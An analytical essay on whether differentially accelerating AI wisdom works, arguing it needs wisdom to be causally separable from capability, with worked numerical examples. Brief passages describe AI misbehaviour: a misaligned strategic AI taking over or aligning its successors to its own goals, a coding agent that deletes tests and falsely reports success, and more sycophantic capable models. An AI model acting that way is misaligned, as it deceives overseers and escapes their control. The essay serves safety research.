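# Why differentially accelerating AI wisdom requires that wisdom be separable from capability

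## What differential acceleration of AI wisdom means

Differential acceleration of AI wisdom is the proposal to make AI systems good at judgment, philosophy and strategy sooner relative to when they become powerful. Its supporters are a fairly small group of researchers and funders, most of whom worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They expect governments, companies and everyone else to face new kinds of decisions because of AI, and to rely on AI for a growing share of the thinking behind them. They want AI to be good at this thinking before the decisions have to be made.

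### Changing the order in which things arrive

Differential acceleration of AI wisdom derives from a more general idea about technology policy. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what policy could still achieve if bans on dangerous technologies failed. He thought they mostly would, because many independent powers share the world, surveillance is limited, and somebody will probably build any feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a weapon that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could destroy humanity. Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they appear. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies, speeding up beneficial ones, and favouring above all those that reduce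 the hazards of the others, a policy he called differential technological development.

In Bostrom's biological example, societies should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as they can. The acceleration has to be differential because speeding up all of biology equally can leave the world exposed for just as long. Suppose that on present trends a small group could engineer a pandemic pathogen from 2035, but rapid vaccine production for any new pathogen would come only in 2040, leaving the world exposed for five years. A programme that speeds up the whole of biology by three years moves the dates to 2032 and 2037, so the exposure still lasts five years. A programme that brings forward only the vaccines, to 2034, eliminates it. Bostrom therefore called developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral"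 for security, though he allowed exceptions, such as work done by countries one has reason to trust.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the researcher Michael Nielsen traces the term to Bostrom's paper and notes that recent interest centres on synthetic biology and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Bostrom's paper also contains an early argument similar to the wisdom proposal. He listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, partly because it "could advise us on policy". He thought it should come before nanotechnology because it would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. People who now want wise AI early still hope for good advice, but they are much more nervous about the AI that would give it.

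Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened the idea to differential intellectual progress in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). This means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. For AI, they wanted work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety to outpace work on making the systems more capable. The broader term matters for what follows because it covers advances that are not technologies in the way a vaccine is, such as a better method for thinking about ethics, which can also come too late.

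### General capability and wisdom

General capability is what a model can do across many kinds of task. Researchers usually summarise it in one score drawn from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

Suppose a health ministry consults an AI adviser about whether to release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, a genetic alteration designed to spread through a wild population of a malaria-transmitting species until the species collapses. An adviser with high general capability can read several hundred papers, write a working simulation of the spread, find statistical errors and draft the regulations in two languages. These skills are useful, but the ministry could still get terrible advice. It also needs the adviser to point out that the simulation relies on one season of field data, that nobody can recall the insects once they are released, and that the probability of their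 crossing the border can only be given as a wide range.

That second kind of help is wisdom in the working sense of good judgment about what to believe and do when goals are unclear, feedback is poor and stakes are high. It is safer to treat wisdom as a cluster of components than as one trait. An adviser might be very good at stating its confidence accurately and still not see which question the ministry should ask.

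The most developed account is *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by eleven psychologists and computer scientists (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues). It defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning those that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale, because the choice will change what the chooser wants, or because nobody can list the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The underlying process may also keep changing, or small differences at the start may produce large ones later. Finally, the situation may be unlike any before it, or the calculation may take too long. The mosquito decision has several of these features.

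On this account, wise people use strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers. They include rules of thumb, causal stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal procedures such as a risk score. People have many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, a doctor should trust her own judgment, but she should also trust colleagues who know more. People therefore need a second level, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), to seek the information a strategy requires, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense.

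Johnson and colleagues name six skills involved in wisdom: intellectual humility, deference to expertise, imagining different ways a scenario could unfold, adapting to context, seeking other perspectives, and balancing people's interests. They illustrate several of them with a world-class cardiologist who recognises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether something unusual about this patient limits how far his knowledge applies, then adopts his view. An AI adviser with her medical knowledge but none of these skills would have given a confident diagnosis at the start.

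One complication for this account is that, according to the same article, most psychological models of wisdom also include concern for other people and the common good. Such concern is partly a disposition, a tendency to use an ability in a certain way. An adviser could be skilled at balancing interests, for example, but not inclined to do so.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the 2024 announcement of a prize contest, defines wisdom more roughly as thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. Its example of something smart but not wise is a plan made of clever steps, each following well from the one before, that ends in actions that defeat the original goal. Cotton-Barratt adds that people also need wisdom to notice that their old way of dividing up a subject had a bad assumption built into it. This definition identifies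 the failures that wisdom avoids but doesn't explain how it avoids them, which the psychologists try to do. The two accounts are compatible, though a system could have all six skills and still make an enormous mistake.

### Philosophical competence and strategic competence

Philosophical competence is one of the two components of the cluster that get most of the attention in this debate. It is skill at questions that have no agreed method. Cotton-Barratt similarly describes philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking things through when one cannot observe the answers.

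The ministry soon faces such a question, because it has to ask whether deliberately driving a species to extinction is wrong. An adviser without philosophical competence might report what most people in a survey believe and treat that as the answer, or apply one ethical theory as though nobody disputed it. A competent adviser would first separate what ecologists can check, such as whether bats and fish depend on the mosquito for food, from what they can't, such as whether a species has value beyond that of its individual members. For the second kind of question, the adviser would show which conclusions depend on which assumptions, test the assumptions against other cases, and say how much confidence the result deserves. It might also notice that the ministry has combined two questions, one about extinction and one about acting without consent.

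Strategic competence is skill at choosing good courses of action in large, contested, long-running situations, which are difficult because other people have their own aims and respond to what one does. Suppose the adviser works out the release schedule that cuts malaria fastest, and the ministry follows it. The neighbouring country treats the arrival of altered mosquitoes as a violation of its territory, a regional ban follows, and the programme ends with malaria about where it started, even though every step was well calculated. A strategically competent adviser would have foreseen the neighbour's reaction and might have recommended a slower sequence, with an agreement first, then a trial on an island, and a clear rule about who can call a halt.

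Strategic competence is the more problematic of the two to promote because it helps whoever has it, including a government planning an invasion.

### Who wants this, and why

Concern about philosophy came first, and the person most closely associated with it is Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency. Dai argues that philosophical difficulties are a core bottleneck for AI safety, that human researchers may be unable to overcome them, and that research into AI philosophical competence and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress) is a possible way out. He reached this view through decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The problems there turned out to be hard, which led him to wonder what philosophers are doing when they work on such problems, and whether AIs will be able to do it. He also fears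 more broadly that technology will keep advancing faster than philosophy, giving people powers they lack the understanding to handle. Dai asks in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* why almost nobody else takes an interest, even as other parts of AI safety attract more money and talent.

Some people have since taken an interest, and the research organisation Forethought interviewed him. The introduction to the interview, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, describes the wisdom of leading AI systems as "their philosophical and strategic competence". It raises the question of whether that competence must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

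Cotton-Barratt ran the 2024 essay contest with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, to get more people thinking about the subject. It offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on what wisdom consists of and how to measure it, which kinds of philosophy language models do well or badly, what preparatory research would help, or which institutions should do the work. The announcement also addressed the objection that this is just work on AI capabilities under a nicer name. Cotton-Barratt answered "Maybe!" and conceded that wisdom is a type of capability. The concern was that a system at a given level of "general smarts" might not have a matching capacity for wisdom, in which case people would automate smart actions before wise ones.

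AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the competition received ninety entries. The judges gave the top prize of $7,000 to Rudolf Laine, three more large prizes to Thane Ruthenis, Chris Leong and Gabriel Recchia, and $500 each to ten runners-up. Dai had been due to judge but withdrew because of timing.

The judges' comments show how little agreement there was on what counts as wisdom. Laine argued that a lot of wisdom comes from amortised optimisation, which means solving a problem by applying what past experience and computation have already worked out instead of searching through the options afresh. For example, a craftsman might make arrows the way his ancestors did. David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise. A craftsman who copies the old method without knowing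 why it is likely to beat anything he could invent is superstitious, not wise. Manley concluded that if wisdom means deep-seeming insight with no visible reasoning behind it, developers may not want to build it. This dispute is a good reason to treat wisdom as a cluster of components, because one can then ask whether each is worth having early without first settling which of them is true wisdom.

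In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden (2024) argues for specifically speeding up AI's ability to analyse the hard questions that AI will raise, such as how likely a system is to turn against its developers, which digital minds deserve moral consideration, and how nations could coordinate if AI progress became explosive. AI may be able to help answer these questions later, but nobody knows whether it will be able to analyse such problems before it is able to cause them.

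A second essay by Finnveden, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), turns this into a goal. ("Epistemics" is shorthand for how people and institutions form their beliefs.) The goal is for AI to have high epistemic capabilities "for a given amount of general capabilities", and for people to have justified trust in them. One proposed measure compares how useful AI is for understanding and predicting the world, which includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, with how useful it is for building new technologies, which includes coding, biological research and robotics. Finnveden tentatively suspects that a tilt towards understanding would be good, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse that better understanding could help people avoid. Finnveden's personal estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people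 came to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, which helps explain why someone worried about takeover would spend time on forecasting tools.

Johnson and colleagues instead base their case on how wisdom would improve AI systems themselves. They expect wiser systems to be more robust in unfamiliar settings, easier to explain, better at cooperating and safer. They also write that AI has become smarter while "its wisdom has not kept pace", a judgment about models from early 2026 or earlier. Companies would pay for most of the benefits they list. Finnveden would count that as a reason for philanthropists to be selective, since others with far more money may do the same work anyway.

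All of these proposals require an available intervention that improves an AI system's judgment more than the general capability it adds would on its own. Without one, work on AI wisdom can make both wisdom and power arrive sooner, but it cannot change which arrives first.

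## Why the strategy needs wisdom to be separable

The argument for differentially accelerating AI wisdom has five premises:

1. Once AI passes some level of general capability, people and AI systems will face decisions in which a bad mistake could be catastrophic and hard to undo.
2. AI with good enough judgment, in wide use by then, would make such mistakes less likely.
3. On default progress, AI will pass the dangerous level before its judgment is good enough.
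4. Some available project would improve AI judgment by more than that project's own effect on general capability would improve it.
5. The extra improvement would be big enough to matter, would last until AI reaches the dangerous level, and would not cause worse problems of its own.

If all five premises hold, funders have a good reason to pay for such projects. Premise 4 is that wisdom is separable from general capability.

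Premises 1 and 2 together imply a deadline. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, recommends building and testing AI tools for collective decision-making now, so that they are widely used by the time of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The deadline is a stage of AI progress and has no fixed date, so anything that speeds up AI in general brings it closer, and that can include a project to make AI wiser.

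Premise 2 is open to question. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Dai describes one way wise AI could help. AI systems with enough strategic competence might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more capable successors, is too dangerous because they are not yet good enough at philosophy, strategy or alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). They could then help people arrange a worldwide pause. One commenter objected that many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but cannot coordinate the world. This is a good objection, since better advice achieves little if nobody can act on it. Dai expects the AIs to help with coordination too, by advising and persuading people, but this would only work if many people use them and listen.

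### The differential effect of a project

Let W stand for how good an AI system's judgment is, C for its general capability, and s for everything else that affects its judgment. Then

W = f(C, s)

which only means that W depends on C and s in some way. Almost anything could be part of s, including the examples a developer trains the model on, the answers that graders reward, and how long the model may think before it replies. Suppose two developers build advisers for the health ministry with the mosquitoes, and both advisers get the same benchmark scores. One developer hired graders who liked confident answers. The other hired graders who checked whether the adviser admitted to having a single season of field data. If the second adviser gives better advice, the difference comes from s.

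A project may change C by an amount ΔC and s by an amount Δs. Its differential effect is the change in W that it causes, minus the change in W that ΔC would have caused by itself. The starting level of W cancels out, which leaves

differential effect = f(C + ΔC, s + Δs) − f(C + ΔC, s)

Both terms contain the higher level of capability, so the difference between them leaves out any wisdom gained by raising capability. If W depends on C alone, changing s does not change W, so the two terms are equal and the differential effect is zero for every project, however clever it is and even if it is called wisdom research.

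Wisdom can depend heavily on capability and still be separable. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that some technologies cannot exist without others, as telescopes cannot exist without a way of making clear glass. But even with clear glass, someone still has to grind the lenses and line them up to make a telescope. Similarly, an adviser may need to be very capable before it can be wise, while equally capable advisers differ a lot in wisdom.

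Treating W as one number is a simplification, because wisdom has several components. Calibration and philosophical competence, for instance, would each have their own function of C and s.

### A worked example

Suppose capability (C) is 100 today and rises by 10 a year, and wisdom (W) equals C − 20. AI becomes dangerous when C reaches 130, and people need W to be 120 by then. By default, C reaches 130 in year 3, when W is only 110, and W reaches 120 a year too late, in year 4.

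Three projects could each add 10 to W. One would do so without affecting C. W would then reach 120 in year 3, just as AI becomes dangerous, and the gap would close.

Another project adds 10 to C, which also adds 10 to W. C now reaches 130 in year 2 and W reaches 120 in year 3. Both dates are a year earlier, but wisdom is still a year late.

The last project adds 10 to W, and 5 of those points come from raising C by 5. That rise in C is the project's capability spillover, the gain in general capability that a project aimed at wisdom also causes. C reaches 130 after two and a half years and W reaches 120 after three, so wisdom is half a year late.

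| Situation | Differential effect | C reaches 130 | W reaches 120 | Wisdom arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | none | year 3 | year 4 | 1 year late |
| Project adds 10 to W alone | 10 | year 3 | year 3 | on time |
| Project adds 10 to C | 0 | year 2 | year 3 | 1 year late |
| Project adds 10 to W, 5 of it through C | 5 | year 2.5 | year 3 | half a year late |
| No project, but W = C | none | year 3 | year 2 | 1 year early |

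W reaches 120 in year 3 with any of the three projects, but they differ in when the danger arrives. A funder who considered only how soon wise AI would arrive would miss this difference and think them equally good.

The example also shows why separability is necessary. Whenever C reaches 130, whether next year or in thirty years, W will be 110 unless somebody has changed s. The missing 10 points must come from something other than C, because any gain in W that comes from raising C brings the danger closer by the same amount.

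In the example, the boost to C comes as a single jump, but a project could instead make C rise faster. If C rose by 20 a year, AI would become dangerous after a year and a half and wise enough after two years, so wisdom would be only six months late. Bostrom made this kind of argument in 2002, suggesting that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology so much that the world would spend less time exposed to dangerous self-copying machines before it had defences. Nielsen calls this "not obvious at all", because superintelligence might help offence more than defence.

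Whether a shorter gap is safer depends on the danger. If there is some chance every month that somebody releases an engineered pathogen, six months of exposure is better than twelve. But the danger may instead lie in one decision, such as whether to let AI systems design their own successors. W will be at 110 when people make that decision, however fast C was rising, and with the shorter gap they will have had half as long to prepare.

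Speed may also be harmful in other ways. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (AI Impacts, 2024), Chris Leong, one of the essay contest's prizewinners, argues that progress in capability favours reckless actors, because they gain resources by racing ahead while responsible actors need time to work out what it would be wise to do. Leong adds that governments cannot adapt to a technology that moves as fast as AI. If Leong is right, a project that only adds to C is harmful, even though it leaves the gap in the table unchanged.

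### Redundant, or just capabilities work?

Critics of the strategy can argue that work on AI judgment is either redundant, because judgment improves along with general capability, or just capabilities work, because people can improve judgment only by making AI more capable. Cotton-Barratt partly conceded the second point when announcing the essay contest. The strength of this argument depends on which of four situations AI is in.

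If wisdom follows capability and arrives in time, as it does when W = C, the critics are right that work on AI wisdom is redundant, and it does some harm if it also raises C. Several people who commented on Dai's post expect wisdom to follow capability in roughly this way. One didn't see why AIs wouldn't "just breeze past this level of competency". Another thought strategic competence was so close to what developers already work on that it would improve regardless. A third thought better general reasoning would be enough, because an AI asked about slowing down would only need to notice that the people with the most expertise disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track.

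Wisdom may also follow capability but arrive too late, as when W = C − 20. This case is easy to confuse with the previous one because wisdom comes automatically in both. The essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy and Wisdom* argues that artificial general intelligence would necessarily develop philosophical competence and wisdom, because efficient reasoning requires them. Ben Goldhaber, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, similarly expects strategic competence to largely track general capability.

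Both could be right without settling when wisdom will arrive. W = C and W = C − 20 rise at the same rate, yet one brings enough wisdom a year early and the other a year late. Anyone who calls the work redundant therefore has to show what W will be when C reaches 130, not just that it will improve regardless. It also matters whose wisdom improves. According to *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy and Wisdom*, an AI that became wise might still leave its human operators as philosophically incompetent as before, unless somebody designed it to help them.

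Where wisdom is automatic but late, critics are right that wisdom research is just capabilities work, since it can raise W only by raising C. The remaining option is to slow or stop C. Slowing it does not let AI judgment catch up. If C rises by 5 a year instead of 10, AI becomes dangerous in year 6 with W still at 110, and W reaches 120 only in year 8. But people gain three more years to prepare in other ways, such as building defences that make an AI with a capability of 130 less dangerous. Stopping C short of 130 would avoid the danger for as long as the stop lasted.

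Bostrom doubted that bans on technologies would hold, but Nielsen thinks he was too dismissive and compares bans to the locks on a house, which will not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Nielsen also thinks public opposition has plausibly stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, without an outright ban, by making them expensive to develop. Sandberg reviews past attempts to restrict technologies and finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but a great many people want it and no single body is in charge of it.

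Some wisdom might still come early enough to help, because recognising that one isn't competent to continue may take less wisdom than continuing safely. Suppose AI advisers could recognise this at W = 105. They would reach that level when C was 125, half a year before the danger, and people who trusted them could stop in time. Dai's proposal for a pause relies on a similar idea. He turned to strategic competence partly because it may be too hard to make AIs good enough at philosophy to guide people through the whole transition.

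Both halves of the dilemma assume that wisdom depends on capability alone. The dilemma fails if wisdom lags behind capability but also depends on something else that people know how to change. The project that added 10 to W without affecting C was neither redundant, since wisdom would have been late without it, nor general capabilities work.

Finnveden, writing for Forethought, gives the most specific reasons to expect such projects to exist. He argues that distinguishing two kinds of AI progress matters for decisions only if people can accelerate one of them separately, and he thinks they may be able to accelerate AI's understanding of the world separately from its ability to build new technologies. Builders usually get better feedback from experiments and can more often rely on precise mathematical models. Technology also tends to come in specialised parts, whereas understanding depends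 more on combining messy information from many fields. Political bias is also more of a problem for understanding. A method that stopped a model from slanting its policy analysis towards the user's party would probably do little to improve its ability to design chips.

Finnveden admits exceptions to all four differences and concludes only that the differences may create some opportunities, which seems about right. They make it plausible that some methods would help judgment more than engineering, but premise 4 requires an actual method, and someone would have to measure its effect on both W and C.

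Leong is more confident and argues that pursuing wisdom technology probably produces fewer capability externalities, or spillovers. This would be welcome, but it isn't enough for premise 4. A project that adds 5 to C, and through C adds 5 to W, has half the spillover of one that adds 10 to C, but its differential effect is still zero and wisdom still arrives a year late.

The remaining possibility is that wisdom lags behind capability and is hard to target, because it depends on something else that nobody knows how to supply. Suppose W is 80 today and rises by 2 a year whatever happens to C, because it depends on slow progress in humanity's understanding of what good philosophy is. W would reach 120 in year 20, seventeen years after AI became dangerous. Work on AI wisdom would fail in this situation, even though it would be neither redundant nor capabilities work.

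Slowing C would help more here than where wisdom follows capability, because judgment would catch up. If C rose by only 1.5 a year, it would reach 130 in year 20 too. Dai fears that improving AI philosophical competence "may well be too hard". If he is right, philosophy is roughly in this position, and research on metaphilosophy still makes some sense because researchers might learn what they would need to change. Other components of wisdom could be in a different position, so one answer to the dilemma may not apply to all of them.

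### Why separability is not enough

A project can satisfy premise 4 and still fail to help, most simply because its effect is too small. The project with a differential effect of 5 still left wisdom half a year late. If the crucial decision came when C reached 130, people would have made it with W at 115 instead of the 120 they needed.

The gain also has to last. Suppose a team adds 10 to W today by writing a procedure listing what current models should consider before they make a forecast. By the time C reaches 130, models may consider all of these things unprompted, in which case the procedure would add nothing. Its differential effect would have fallen from 10 in year 0 to zero in year 3, when people need it.

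Finnveden expects many short-run improvements to stop mattering after a couple of years, for two reasons. Methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge (the "bitter lesson"), and AI companies have huge incentives to do some of the same work with far more money. He therefore prefers projects that would become more useful as computation became cheaper, such as getting AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions.

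People also have to use what the project produces. Sandberg mentions permissive action links, devices that in the 1960s began to reduce the risk of someone misusing a nuclear weapon. The devices were mandatory, but the military resented them, took many years to implement them, and may even have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A government could likewise buy a wise AI adviser because a law requires it and then ignore its recommendations.

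It may also be hard to tell whether a project makes the world safer at all. Sandberg's clear examples of differential development include encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Engineers can develop it before powerful quantum computers exist, and it directly addresses the problem they would cause. He thinks the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good with bad. An AI that gives good advice about almost anything is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive but might make its owner more willing to strike first. He recommends that independent people from diverse backgrounds regularly re-evaluate such judgments, and this would be sensible for AI wisdom too.

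The most serious problem is that the AI may use its better judgment for its own ends. Dai warns that if AIs of near-human ability are not aligned, work on their strategic competence could backfire by helping them take over. A commenter on his post described a worse version, in which a moderately misaligned but strategically competent AI works out how to make its more capable successors share its goals. In the example, such work could add 10 to W and nothing to C, which is the best possible differential effect, and the result would still be a disaster.

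### Dai's question to Goldhaber

Dai raised the problem of separability with Goldhaber in 2026. Goldhaber had argued that AI advisers with good epistemics would warn people against an intelligence explosion if it was dangerous. He used "good epistemics" to mean, roughly, consistently using reliable methods to find out what is true and avoiding self-deception. He argued that humanity could coordinate around the warning if different people's advisers also had enough in common to trust one another's reasoning.

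Dai replied that AI systems need far more data than humans do to learn, but developers make up for this by training them on a lot of data very quickly. As a result, AIs can become superhuman where data or feedback is plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, while they lag behind in philosophy and long-term strategy. A programmer can often find out within seconds whether a piece of code passes its tests, but a government that adopts a thirty-year policy towards a rival sees one outcome, thirty years later, and never finds out what a different policy would have done.

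Dai therefore asked whether AIs could have good epistemics in fields with little data without a large increase in their general capabilities. The obvious approach is to make AIs at least as good as humans at learning from small amounts of data, which Dai finds frightening because it would help with so much else. An AI that could learn strategy from a few dozen comparable historical cases could probably also learn a difficult laboratory technique from a handful of failed attempts. Researchers who set out to improve W would also have raised C, perhaps by a lot. Goldhaber suggested a couple of other possible routes, including better feedback on fuzzy reasoning, but whether they work well enough is an open question.

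Dai also asked how to keep people working on good epistemics from succeeding before the world is ready in other areas, such as alignment, if good epistemics does require a large increase in general capability. This is a problem even for projects that satisfy premise 4. Suppose a new method of learning from little data adds 30 to C and 40 to W. Of the gain in W, 30 comes through C, so the differential effect is 10, which is exactly enough to stop wisdom from being late. But C reaches 130 immediately. If alignment researchers were going to finish their work in year 3, just in time, they will now finish three years too late.

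Supporters could answer that wise AIs would help finish the alignment research or advise everyone to wait for it. Dai has similarly hoped that philosophically competent AIs would want to help people align the next generation of AIs. But he meant AIs that are already aligned, and in this example the wise AIs arrive three years before anyone knows how to align them.

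## Kinds of separability and how each is tested

The claim that wisdom is separable from capability has four meanings in this debate, and each needs its own test. For example, one person may be making a point about what the words mean, while another is predicting what will happen if a developer trains a model on better examples.

| Kind of separability | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Wisdom and capability are different things | Describe a system that has one without the other, and check for contradictions |
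| Statistical | Scores for wisdom and capability vary independently across models | Give many models both kinds of test and correlate the results |
| Causal | Some intervention changes wisdom by more than its effect on capability explains | Change one thing about a model and measure both |
| Temporal | Wisdom reaches the level people need later than capability reaches the dangerous level, or earlier | Record when successive models pass each level |

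The strategy needs causal separability. Premise 4 is about what a project would do, so to test it researchers have to intervene or find a natural experiment.

### Why the other kinds are not enough

Wisdom and capability might be different things and still be impossible to improve separately. The area and perimeter of a square are different quantities, but nobody can increase one without increasing the other. A philosopher can describe, without contradiction, an adviser that is very good at running simulations but very bad at choosing which ones to run. Even so, every known training method might improve both skills together.

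Statistical separability may also fail to help because the test is bad. If thirty models were given wisdom scores by coin toss, the scores would have roughly no correlation with capability, because they would measure nothing. Even real variation may be of little use, since equally capable models might differ in philosophical competence only because their training began with different random numbers. A developer could then train several models and keep the wisest, but this would require a good test of philosophical competence and enough money to train a frontier model several times.

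The worked example with W = C − 20 showed that temporal separability is not enough. Wisdom arrived a year late in that example, and the only possible response was to slow capability down.

Conversely, a high correlation between wisdom and capability does not prove that only capability matters. Suppose a model's wisdom W equals C − 20 + s, where C is its capability and s is the number of points that a course of training in judgment adds. Three developers release models with capabilities of 100, 110 and 120. The poorest developer skips the course, the next pays for half of it, worth 5 points, and the richest pays for all of it, worth 10. Their models score 80, 95 and 110 for wisdom. Ranking the models by wisdom gives the same order as ranking them by capability, even though the course adds up to 10 points of wisdom and no capability.

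### Chang's step from a definition to an engineering claim

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, calls intelligence and wisdom "separable architectural properties", which sounds like a claim about what engineers can build. Chang defines intelligence as pursuing a given objective, and wisdom as asking whether anyone should pursue it and within what limits. In one example, a coding agent is told to clean up a software project's repository. It deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The agent has followed the instruction competently, but the project is now harder to repair because programmers needed the tests to detect faults.

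Chang proposes adding a separate layer above the part of the system that solves problems. Before the system acts, this layer has to state how far ahead it is considering consequences, whose interests it is counting, and which losses nobody could undo. It can then rewrite the objective, refuse it, choose an easily reversed holding action, or refer the decision to people. In the mosquito case, such a layer would have made the adviser state that nobody can recall the insects and that the neighbouring country has a stake in the decision.

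This design seems sensible. It is harder to tell whether the arguments for distinguishing wisdom from intelligence also support the claim that people can build one without the other. Chang defends the distinction against what the paper calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, which holds that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system does anyway. On this view, such a system would look further ahead and avoid irreversible losses because doing so improves its chances of achieving any goal.

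Chang's main reply is that a system with a fixed goal does not gain the authority to question the goal by getting better at pursuing it. This is true if intelligence means the ability to pursue a given goal. But general capability also includes finding faults in somebody's goal, and a more capable model might well do that better, so the reply may not hold for general capability.

Chang also appeals to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence with a terrible goal is therefore a coherent possibility. But the thesis is about goals, and such a superintelligence might pursue its goal with superb judgment about evidence, timing and how its opponents will react. It would count as unwise only if wisdom includes caring about the right things. The thesis is also conceptual, so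 it doesn't show which goals today's training methods tend to produce.

Chang then cites Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so the Sirens' song could not lure him to his death. Once he was tied up, his safety no longer depended on his thinking clearly, and Chang concludes that wisdom can exist without continuous intelligence. But somebody had to foresee the danger before the ship got there, and Chang's layer would also need foresight for each new decision. Working out that a gene drive might cross a border, and that neighbouring countries would object, takes knowledge of ecology and politics. A weak model with the layer would answer all three questions, but incorrectly.

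Finally, Chang observes that language models have become dramatically more capable in three years and still have problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (stating invented facts). This is evidence that more capability has not been enough to fix these problems so far. But the problems would also persist if fixing them depended on something nobody knew how to supply.

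Chang acknowledges that the paper has no formulas for the quantities the layer would compute and no empirical validation. Chang also concedes that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp. A system that learns from records of human deliberation may pick up habits that look wise without any special layer.

The engineering claim is therefore a hypothesis, but researchers could test it fairly easily. They could give one model the same set of difficult decisions with and without the layer, allow it equal time to think, and have judges compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. They would also need to run ordinary benchmarks both ways, in case the extra checking made the system better at everything.

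### The Safetywashing study

Verbal arguments about which abilities are distinct have a poor record in this field, judging by the most extensive statistical test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks meant to measure AI safety mostly measure general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The models they tested are now old, but their method is still the obvious starting point for testing whether wisdom and capability vary independently.

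They collected scores on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical questions, common sense and other subjects. They did this for 26 chat models, which developers have trained to converse, and separately for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and each model's value on it is its capabilities score:

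capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and so on. A benchmark that better distinguishes strong models from weak ones gets a larger weight.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in benchmark scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Ren and colleagues list example chat models with scores from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B. Larger models did not always score higher. For example, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, while Falcon 40B, with five times as many parameters, scored 0.54.

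Ren and colleagues then tested the same models on safety benchmarks and calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and the capabilities score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100% if both put the models in the same order, around zero if the orders are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues arranged every measure so that a higher score meant a safer model. As an example of a high correlation, they cite the 81.5% between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. In chat models, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

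About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be highly correlated with capability. These are the chat-model results closest to wisdom:

| Measure | What a good score requires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
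| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| Brier score | Giving accurate probabilities | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching stated confidence to actual accuracy | 20.1% |

The correlations for the two calibration measures use the model's accuracy on a large multiple-choice test instead of the capabilities score. They differ so much because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

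TruthfulQA, which appears to test intellectual honesty, ranked models in much the same order as a general exam would. However, the more capable chat models were also more sycophantic, so an organisation that chose its adviser by benchmark scores would have tended to get one more inclined to tell it what it wanted to hear.

The two ethics results fit the distinction between an ability and a disposition. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but worse at acting on them in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest the same distinction, between tests of knowledge and tests of propensity, but warn against relying on it without measuring. Results on BBQ, a test of social bias, support their caution. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for questions whose context leaves the answer open and 76.8% for questions whose context settles it. Such a large difference within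 one benchmark would have been hard to predict by argument alone.

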